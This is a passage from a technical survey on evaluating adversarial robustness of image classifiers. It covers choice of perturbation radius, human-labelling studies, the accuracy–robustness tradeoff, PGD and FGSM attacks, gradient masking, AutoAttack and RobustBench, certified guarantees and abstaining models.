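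They looked for such images on MNIST. Their algorithm takes a digit, say an 8, and searches the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts that don't change which digit it is. It then makes the 8 more like that digit while staying within the permitted ball. The ℓ0 version groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some of the clusters into the 8. Successful ℓ0 examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

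Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Attack on MNIST | Share of digits that changed class for people |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

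A radius of 0.3 passes the separation test on MNIST, but about a quarter of the digits can be changed into a different digit within that radius. This is possible because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, while the altered digits are not. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain the altered digits. Separation in the data therefore shows that a classifier can satisfy the formula, but not that the labels in the formula are right.

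A mathematical proof of robustness doesn't help here. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues published a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4, meaning that for 87% of the test digits, the network's answer is correct and provably stays the same under every change in the ball. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its answer matched the people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed only that the network's answer would stay the same, and for many of these digits the answer should have changed.

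Undefended networks also misread many of these digits, but less often. On the automated ℓ∞ examples at radius 0.3 that had changed class for people, an undefended network agreed with the new label in 33% of cases, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed in none. The sample is small, since the team made only 100 examples per attack and discarded the failures. The trend across radii is more convincing. Among networks trained at radii from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than the undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more.

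Such networks still do well on the ordinary test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by features that predict the label in MNIST but have little to do with what makes a digit an 8. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fair clue to an 8 in MNIST, and it remains one when every pixel changes by 0.4, so training for robustness at 0.4 favors networks that rely on it. Adding small rotations and shifts during training brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

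A smaller radius does not fully solve the problem. In one of the team's ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is invisible. An ℓ2 ball small enough to exclude the pineapple therefore also excludes some harmless noise, and the model may react to that noise. A better measure of distance would have to rank every change that preserves the label below every change that alters it. But such a measure would make it possible to classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing the measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

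They also cite other researchers' warnings about colour photographs. A pattern of size 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, which is a separate ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people. The separation rule's limit is 27/255, so here too it permits a radius at which the original label may no longer be correct.

### What people see at 8/255

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues ran a small human study at the standard CIFAR-10 radius. They had trained a network that withstood AutoAttack, a widely used suite of four attacks, on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images, a record at the time. The network misclassified the attacked versions of the other 2,629. Three team members and GPT-4, then a leading AI model, labelled all of these attacked images and stated whether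 their confidence was high or low. The three people then labelled the unattacked versions.

The researchers accepted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the network's 2,629 apparent errors (28%) were on invalid images, which made up 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the raters made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

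If people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. This assumption is generous, since people would probably mislabel some images that the network gets right. An average of 90.46% corresponds to about 64% accuracy on the 2,629 difficult images alone, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

The attack doesn't account for all of the missing 10%. The raters' accuracy was 25% higher on the unattacked versions of the same images but still below 90%, so some of the photographs were hard to read from the start. The three raters are also a narrow sample, since they all belong to the research team. However, the attack searched for the network's weaknesses, not people's, and a search aimed at human perception might find label changes in many more of the balls.

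The result nevertheless agrees with a separate prediction by Bartoldson and colleagues, who used hundreds of training runs to extrapolate how robust accuracy grows with network size, data quantity and data quality. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching even that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Part of what looks like a persistent weakness of the networks may therefore come from a radius large enough for the attacker to change an input until its original label no longer clearly fits.

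Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the radius and removing the invalid images from the test. On the remaining 9,273 images, their network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. This makes the score easier to interpret, but the list of invalid images comes from attacks on one network, and attacks on another would probably make different images invalid. Removing test images also doesn't address training, where the team has preliminary evidence that attacks create invalid images too.

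### Accuracy on unaltered inputs

A larger radius also lowers a model's accuracy on unaltered images. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 at several radii. Its accuracy on these images was 95.1% after ordinary training, 93.1% at a radius of 1/255, 88.5% at 4/255 and 84.1% at 8/255. The test accuracy of the biomedical classifiers in *Useful nonrobust features* also fell slightly between 4/255 and 8/255.

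Researchers disagree about whether this loss is inevitable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task where it is. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d further features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small, so each one alone is almost useless for predicting the label.

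With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. Its sign matches y more than 99% of the time, more often than the first feature does. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature towards the wrong side, which moves the mean to −0.03y. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The same attacker can change the first feature by at most 0.06, which is small compared with the distance of 2 between its two values.

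A cleverer classifier cannot avoid this. Call an example odd if its first feature has the wrong sign, which happens with probability 1 − p. A classifier with a total error of δ can be wrong on at most a share δ/(1 − p) of the odd examples. On nearly all of them, it must follow the weak features against the first one. The attacker exploits exactly this habit. Shifting the weak features of a normal example by 2η makes it indistinguishable from an odd example of the opposite class, and the classifier then gives the wrong answer just as reliably. Counting both kinds of example leads to the theorem:

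$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95, the bound on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% ordinary and 95% robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy is part of the task itself.

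Yang and colleagues reply that real images do not resemble this task. The task's random noise has no upper limit, so the two classes overlap and no gap r exists between them. The theorem also requires a radius of at least 2η, the distance between the two class centres in each weak feature. In the four image collections, the gap between classes is several times the usual radius. By the separation rule, some classifier therefore has perfect ordinary and robust accuracy on those images, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss comes from current training methods.

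Their own experiments show that training may not find a robust classifier even when one exists. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, an adversarially trained network reached a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, dropout raised robust accuracy on test images from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering ordinary accuracy.

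Later work also attributes the difficulty to the amount of data needed. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies linear classifiers on data whose classes are well separated. In this setting, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows with the number of values in each input, while the number needed for ordinary learning does not depend on it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise finds that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

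The reply therefore refutes the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these image collections, but a developer with limited data will still see accuracy fall as the radius grows. The reply also holds only if the classes are separate. Where they overlap, as when healthy and ill patients can have the same laboratory value, the example of Tsipras and colleagues may describe the problem better.

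### Curves and ranges instead of one radius

Because any single radius is open to dispute, several groups recommend reporting results for many. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting accuracy against ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) wants this robustness–perturbation curve to drive evaluation altogether. To draw it, one runs a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes the model err on each input. If d(xᵢ) is the size of that change for the i-th of n inputs, and zero for an input that the model already gets wrong, the curve is

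$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of inputs with } d(x_i)>\varepsilon}{n}$$

An attack may miss the smallest change and return a larger one, so the estimated curve can lie above the true curve but never below it.

Curves show when a ranking depends on the radius, as the ranking of ResNet and CapsNet did under threshold attacks. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), one defence is more accurate than a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. The comparison at 0.15 deserves less weight because that radius is above both the separation limit of 0.106 and the 25/255 (about 0.098) at which changes can mislead people.

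A curve therefore still needs end points, and *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) gives a rule for choosing them. The lower end is the largest radius at which an adversarially trained model under attack is about as accurate as an ordinary model on unattacked images. The upper end is the radius at which the adversarially trained model's accuracy drops below 25% or the images begin to confuse people, whichever comes first. *RoBIC* (2021) reduces the curve to one number, the size of change that halves the model's initial accuracy. Models can then be compared without choosing a radius, but two curves that cross can have the same number.

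Training can also do without a fixed radius. Faghri and colleagues revisit a definition from robust optimisation in which the radius is the quantity to maximise:

$$\max\;\varepsilon\quad\text{such that the model classifies } x_i+\delta \text{ correctly for all } i \text{ and all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

The definition works only if some model can fit every training example, as large networks usually can. But it doesn't account for whether a change alters the true label. On MNIST, the largest feasible radius is about 0.37, and people already see some digits change class at 0.3.

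Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, treat the same difficulty for decisions in general. They illustrate it with a company that must place a service hub without knowing exactly where its customers live. If the uncertainty set is very large, the robust solution is the geometric centre of the whole region, whatever the customer data suggest, and the guarantee on cost is too weak to be of use. Their method considers uncertainty sets U_γ of every size γ at once. For each size it compares the worst-case cost of a decision d with the best worst-case cost that anyone could achieve if they knew γ in advance:

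$$\text{regret}(d,\gamma)=\max_{u\in U_\gamma}\mathrm{cost}(d,u)\;-\;\min_{d'}\max_{u\in U_\gamma}\mathrm{cost}(d',u)$$

The method then looks for a decision that limits this regret at all sizes. Kurtz and van Parys derive exact solutions for problems with a simple linear structure, a class that does not include training neural networks.

Hou and Liu train a threat-conditional neural network for a range of radii by giving it ε as a second input alongside the image. Most of the network is common to all radii, and a small added part, which increases the number of parameters by 4.6%, rescales and shifts the internal features according to ε. During training, the algorithm draws the attack radius at random and gives extra weight to zero. The table compares this network with networks trained at one fixed radius, using a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 20-step PGD attack.

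| Training radius | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| ε as an input | 93.9% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

The conditional network beats the fixed-radius networks at every attacked radius in the table and loses only 1.2 points on unaltered images. Drawing the radius at random without giving the network its value works less well, with 87.6% on unaltered images and 39.2% at 8/255. Hou and Liu claim that their network matches or surpasses a full set of specialised ones, but their results on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, contradict this. With a larger network design, the conditional version reached 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the network trained at that radius.

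The conditional network also needs a value of ε when it is in use. The operator does not know how large an attacker's change will be, so they have to set ε in advance, much as a developer would have done before training. However, they can revise it later without training a new model.

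## Searching the set for the worst case

After choosing the norm and the radius, a developer has to solve the inner maximisation, which means finding the allowed change that raises the loss the most. For a linear classifier, the dual norm gives the exact solution. But a neural network's loss can have many separate peaks inside the ball, and no formula identifies the highest, so an algorithm has to search for it. Adversarial training and the tests that follow it both depend on how well this search works.

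### FGSM and PGD

The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step recipe that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss, and sgn replaces each slope in it with its sign, +1 or −1. If the loss were linear throughout an ℓ∞ ball, this step would reach the worst change. But in a neural network, the slopes change on the way to the edge of the ball, so the direction that was best at x may not lead to a high loss.

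PGD recalculates the slopes as it goes. It starts from a random point in the ball and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here xᵗ is the altered input after t steps, and α is the step size, usually smaller than ε. Π is projection, which moves any point outside x + S to the nearest point inside. For an ℓ∞ ball, projection clips each value to within ε of its original. For images, a further clip keeps every value in the valid range.

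For example, take the two-value input x = (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.2, and suppose that the loss near x is

$$L=2+2\delta_1-\delta_2+10\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

The gradient of the loss is (2 + 10δ₂, −1 + 10δ₁), which equals (2, −1) at the unaltered input. FGSM therefore chooses δ = (0.3, −0.3). The loss there is 2 + 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.9 = 2, the same as before the attack. Suppose PGD starts at δ = (0.2, −0.1), where the loss is 2.3.

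| Iteration | Gradient | δ after the step | δ after projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1) | 2.8 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3) | 3.2 |

After two iterations the altered input is (0.8, 0.8). Further steps move the point outside the ball, and projection returns it to the same corner. This loss is linear in each value separately, so its maximum lies at a corner of the ball. Comparing the four corners confirms that 3.2 is the highest loss in S.

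PGD can end at a different point if it starts elsewhere. At δ = (−0.2, −0.25) the gradient is (−0.5, −3), so PGD moves to the opposite corner, (−0.3, −0.3), and stays there with a loss of 2.6. That corner is a local maximum: its loss is higher than at nearby points in the set but lower than the maximum over the whole set. Careful evaluators therefore run PGD from several random starting points and keep the worst result.

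Other norms need a different step. For ℓ2, PGD moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and projects by shrinking any change that is too long. For ℓ1, the steepest step changes only the value with the largest slope, which is very slow for an image with thousands of values. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduces an ℓ1 attack that moves all the values with the largest slopes together and skips those already at the end of their valid range.

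### Why an attack gives only one bound

Every change that an attack tries lies in S, so the loss it finds cannot exceed the worst loss in S. It is a lower bound on the inner maximum. For accuracy the direction is reversed. An attack that finds an error proves that the model is not robust at that input, whereas an attack that finds none may have missed one. Hence

$$\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under the attack}$$

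An evaluator can tighten this upper bound on robust accuracy by running several attacks and counting an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every perturbation in the set.

The same gap affects training, because the algorithm lowers the loss on the changes it finds. That loss can fall because the model has become more robust or because the search has become worse at finding errors, and the training curve looks the same in both cases.

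### The case for PGD in 2017

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD searches well enough in practice. They ran it on five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 100,000 random starting points per image, for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the losses there were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

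They then trained networks on PGD examples and attacked them with searches of increasing strength.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, more steps | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |
| PGD on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

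Testing the CIFAR-10 network only with FGSM would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten points. In the last row, the attacker computes the changes on another network with the same design and applies them to the target. This imitates an attacker who cannot see the target's gradients, and it gives a much looser bound on robust accuracy.

The clustered losses are weaker evidence than the number of restarts suggests, because they show only that gradient searches reach similar losses on a few images. If the gradients lead away from a high, narrow peak, all 100,000 runs will miss it, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such peaks. Later attacks provide a better test. Around late 2020, the leaderboard RobustBench listed their CIFAR-10 network at 44.04% accuracy under a stronger suite of attacks, less than two points below the 45.8% reported in 2017. For this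 network and this S, the original search was nearly as effective as the later attacks.

### What Danskin's theorem would justify

After the search, the algorithm holds the altered inputs fixed and adjusts θ by an ordinary gradient step on them. But the worst change itself depends on θ, because a different model has different weaknesses, so it is not obvious that the algorithm may treat it as fixed. A classic result in optimisation, Danskin's theorem, gives conditions under which it may. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss at x + δ and φ(θ) for its maximum over S. If S is closed and bounded, g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ, and a single change δ\* attains the maximum, then

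$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

The gradient of the worst-case loss is then the gradient of the loss at the worst change. A small adjustment of θ may also move the maximum, but near a maximum this barely affects the loss.

A norm ball is closed and bounded, but the other conditions can fail. ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and other common neural network components put kinks in the loss where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up a negligible part of the space, so training should practically never land on one.

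More seriously, PGD may return a local maximum, like the corner with a loss of 2.6 in the example. The theorem then applies only to some smaller set S′ in which that change is the worst. The gradient step lowers the worst loss in S′, but the loss at the global maximum may stay the same or rise.

Several changes in S may also tie for the highest loss. A step against the gradient at one of them can then raise the worst-case loss, although Mądry and colleagues claim that such a step at any maximiser lowers it. Suppose a model has one parameter, currently θ = 0, and two changes in S cause losses of 1 + θ and 1 − 2θ, which both equal 1. A step of 0.1 against the gradient of the first loss takes θ to −0.1, which lowers that loss to 0.9 but raises the other to 1.2.

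The theorem therefore makes the method plausible but doesn't prove that it works for neural networks. The main evidence is experimental. In the 2017 runs, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, and the resulting CIFAR-10 network remained robust to later attacks.

### Overfitting to a weak attack

Seven-step PGD needs seven gradient calculations per batch before the weight update, while FGSM needs only one. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture and radius. It correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM examples and 90.3% of unaltered images, but 0.0% of examples produced by seven-step PGD.

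One-step attacks produce a narrow range of changes, and the network had learned to handle those without becoming robust to the rest of S. A test that used only FGSM would have made the network look almost perfect. PGD examples computed on a separately trained copy also reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, so an attacker could defeat the network without access to its gradients. The problem is milder at small radii, because the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar changes.

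Newer one-step methods can still fail in this way. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one of them, N-FGSM, with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100. N-FGSM was within about one point of PGD training at the first three noise levels, but at the fourth its robust accuracy was 0.00%, compared with 4.13% for PGD training. A modified version designed to prevent this collapse reached 3.46%.

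Training against a strong attack can also fail if the network is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks learned to give every image the same label, even though ordinary training could make them accurate.

### Gradient masking and the ℓ2 result on MNIST

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though the model misclassifies some nearby inputs. The model then looks robust to any search that relies on gradients. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner addressed the problem in their 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

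PGD training can itself produce masking, as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues illustrates. They trained it against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They then tested it with PGD against ℓ2 changes and reported that it resisted these too, and was still quite accurate at a radius of 4.5, where the altered digits could confuse people.

Tramèr and Boneh retrained a network of the same design and tested it on 1,000 digits, where it withstood ℓ∞ attacks on 91.1%. It also appeared robust to ℓ2 changes when tested with PGD alone, but adding other attacks reduced its accuracy at a radius of only 2 to 11.3%, hardly better than the 8.5% of an undefended network. A network trained directly against ℓ2 changes reached 71.8% at the same radius, so resistance to such changes is possible.

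The cause lies in the first layer. Mądry and colleagues had found that their network used only three of its 32 filters there, and that each of the three compared single pixels with a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh found similar filters in their network, which compute

$$z=\max\big(0,\;a\,(x_i-0.3)\big)$$

for a pixel value xᵢ and some positive number a. Most pixels in MNIST are black, with a value of 0. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.3 cannot lift them above the threshold, so the network is genuinely protected from those changes. An ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 2 can raise 25 black pixels to 0.4, because 25 × 0.4² = 4 = 2². Each of these pixels then passes the threshold. But as long as a pixel is below 0.3, a slight increase changes nothing, so its slope is zero and PGD has no reason to raise it.

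Masking also distorted the training objective. The network trained against ℓ∞ changes had a lower loss on PGD's ℓ1 and ℓ2 examples than the networks trained on those examples, even though those networks were far more robust. Ranking the networks only by this loss, which adversarial training minimises, would have put the least robust one first.

### Checks on an attack

The simplest check is to add steps and restarts to the search until accuracy stops falling. A plateau is some evidence that the search has found the worst case, but a different attack may still lower accuracy, because every run of one method has the same weaknesses. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), accuracy levelled off as the number of restarts grew, but stayed above the accuracy under a more varied suite of attacks.

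A second method should therefore work without gradients. Decision-based attacks use only the label the model returns. One of them, the Boundary Attack, starts from an image the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. It can cross the flat regions where PGD stalls, and Tramèr and Boneh used it to look for gradient masking in ℓ2. PGD is missing errors if an attack without gradients, or one computed on a separate copy of the model, succeeds more often than PGD does on the model itself.

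Other checks follow from the definition of S. A ball with a larger radius contains every smaller ball around the same input, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as ε increases. If measured accuracy rises, as in one test on chest X-rays, the attack at the larger radius has missed successful changes that it found at the smaller one. On MNIST, the accuracy of the 2017 network under ℓ∞ attack dropped sharply when ε went slightly above 0.3, as expected from its threshold filters.

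With an unlimited radius, an attack that works properly must reduce accuracy to zero for any model that uses more than one label. An attack that passes this test may still fail at small radii, because even a poor search can succeed when almost any large change causes an error.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For years, researchers chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences, which made published accuracies hard to compare. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, removes most of these choices. It runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square, changes random square patches and needs no gradients, so it offers some protection against gradient masking. According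 to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), RobustBench still uses AutoAttack as its standard tool.

Around late 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard included four published CIFAR-10 defences with robust accuracies of 1.35% or less, although they classified between 89% and 94% of unaltered images correctly. One of them, which had appeared at a major conference that year, scored 0.26%. Where defenders had reported a stronger attack on their own model, RobustBench listed the lower accuracy, but the difference was never more than 0.06 percentage points. *Scaling Adversarial Training* similarly found that adding another strong attack to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.02 points.

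These comparisons cover conventional networks and may not hold for unusual designs. A fixed test also encourages defences that resist its four attacks but may fail against others. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the leaderboard, therefore welcomes adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for one defence. These attacks take a lot of work and are hard to standardise, so the leaderboard restricts the kinds of model it accepts instead of requiring an adaptive attack on each.

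*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary classifiers with all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards. The table shows the most robust model on each leaderboard.

| Data set and S | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
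| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

These were the best leaderboard results in July 2026, but the newest model listed dates from 2024, so better networks may exist elsewhere. The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models also differ in design. All the listed models lost an average of 7.6 points of accuracy for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

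On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy has risen by about 31 points since Mądry and colleagues trained their network. Much of the rise came from larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% by training a network on 500 million samples, with seven synthetic images for every real one. Another of their networks, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

All four leaders in the table use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training. In a test with 50-step PGD, it raised a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 76.36% to 78.21% and hardly changed its accuracy on unaltered images. A network of the same design scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, about three points lower, so even 50 steps of PGD give a noticeably looser bound.

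### Searching for the smallest change

AutoAttack tests one radius at a time, whereas a minimum-norm attack estimates the whole robustness–perturbation curve from a single search. *Adversarial Frontiers* describes how to turn PGD into a minimum-norm attack. The attack first treats the model as linear and estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the score margin by the dual norm of the gradient, as for classifiers A and B. It then searches repeatedly, shrinking the radius after it finds an error and expanding it otherwise, and keeps the smallest successful change.

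No single method is best for every image, so the evaluation runs several and keeps the smallest change that any of them finds. To limit computation, an algorithm chose combinations of attacks using 17 defended networks and then tested them on 13 others. The largest combination used up to 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. AutoAttack used about 200 to 7,000 queries on the same 13 networks, with the most on the most robust ones.

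For ℓ2 at the usual radii, the large combination found at least as many errors as AutoAttack on all 13 networks, and accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average. One ImageNet network had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack's ℓ∞ scores therefore look close to what current attacks can achieve, but some of its ℓ2 scores are clearly too high.

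The radius also affected AutoAttack's rankings of defences. Under ℓ2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as the radius varied. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places.

Minimum-norm curves can save work when a developer compares a new model with an established one. More searching can only lower a curve, so *Adversarial Frontiers* recommends rejecting the new model without further tests if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below the established model's curve after 12,000. This assumes that the established model's curve is nearly exact, since a stronger attack could lower it too. The assumption is least safe for a model that masks its gradients, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients.

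## What kind of guarantee: one input, all inputs, or most of the set

An attack that finds no error does not prove that none exists. Two developers can therefore agree on the perturbation set S, both call their model robust, and mean different things. The table lists the inputs and changes each claim covers. F(x) is the label the classifier gives to x, and y is the correct label.

| Claim | Meaning |
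|---|---|
| No failure found at x | F(x + δ) = y for every δ that an attack tried |
| Local worst-case guarantee at x | F(x + δ) = y for every δ in S |
| Certified accuracy | the share of test inputs for which a proof establishes the local guarantee |
| Global guarantee | F(x + δ) = F(x) for every possible input x and every δ in S |
| Probabilistic robustness of at least 1 − ρ at x | F(x + δ) = y with probability at least 1 − ρ, for a random δ from S |

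If the local guarantee holds at x, no change in S can cause an error there, whether it is chosen by an attack or drawn at random. Failed attacks and random draws that cause no errors do not prove the guarantee, because both may miss the harmful changes.

Certified accuracy counts local guarantees over a test set. It doesn't cover the next input that arrives, although a developer can run the same proof on that input before relying on the answer. A proof method may also fail on an input that is in fact safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

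$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under the attack}$$

The global guarantee compares F(x + δ) with F(x) rather than y because most possible inputs have no known correct label. It therefore covers stability but not correctness, so a model that gives every input the same label satisfies it.

The word "local" has two meanings in this field. A local guarantee covers every change in S around one input. A local maximum of the loss is a single change in S, such as the corner where PGD stopped with a loss of 2.6. An attack that stops there without causing an error therefore does not establish a local guarantee.

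### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

If the inputs form a connected space, such as the cube of all images with values from 0 to 1, no classifier F that uses at least two labels can give the same label to every pair of inputs at most ε apart, however small ε > 0 is. Suppose such an F existed and labeled image a "cat" and image b "dog". We could divide the straight line from a to b into steps no longer than ε. The label couldn't change from one end of a step to the other, so a and b would have the same label, which is a contradiction.

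Any two images are at most 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so with ε = 8/255 the walk takes at most 32 steps. Rounding pixel values to 256 levels does not change the result, because a walk in steps of one level still connects any two images. For connected spaces without straight lines, the same proof works with open sets. The set of inputs labelled "cat" is open, meaning it contains a small ball around each of its points, and so is the set of all other inputs. A connected space cannot be split into two non-empty open sets.

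This result is compatible with the separation rule, which requires robustness only at the images in a data set. The images on the walk where the label changes may be blends of a cat and a dog that nobody will ever submit. But the result means that a developer cannot promise robustness for every possible input and has to promise something weaker.

Researchers have weakened global robustness in several ways, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) notes that they have no agreed definition of it. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) considers a version that accepts ties, which requires a strip between two classes where both labels have equal scores and either one counts as correct. Only very artificial functions have such a strip. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead requires robustness only where the network's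 confidence in its label exceeds a threshold, and computes the smallest threshold for which the guarantee holds.

### Refusing to answer near the boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let the model abstain. They add an output ⊥, which here means "no answer", and call a model globally robust if

$$\|x_1-x_2\|\le\varepsilon\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;F(x_1)=F(x_2)\;\text{ or }\;F(x_1)=\bot\;\text{ or }\;F(x_2)=\bot$$

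The path from the cat image to the dog image now crosses a strip, at least ε wide, where the model abstains. A model that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so the aim is to keep the strip away from real inputs.

To decide when to abstain, their method uses Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant Kᵢ of class i's score fᵢ is the most that the score can change per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose class j has the highest score at x. The model answers j only if

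$$f_j(x)\;>\;f_i(x)+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every other class } i$$

A change of size ε can lower the top score by at most Kⱼε and raise a rival by at most Kᵢε. If the inequality holds, no rival can overtake the top class, so the local guarantee follows. For example, suppose the scores are 5 and 3 and both constants are 4. With ε = 0.2, the gap of 2 could shrink by at most 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the model answers. With ε = 0.3, the bound is 2.4, which exceeds the gap, so the model abstains.

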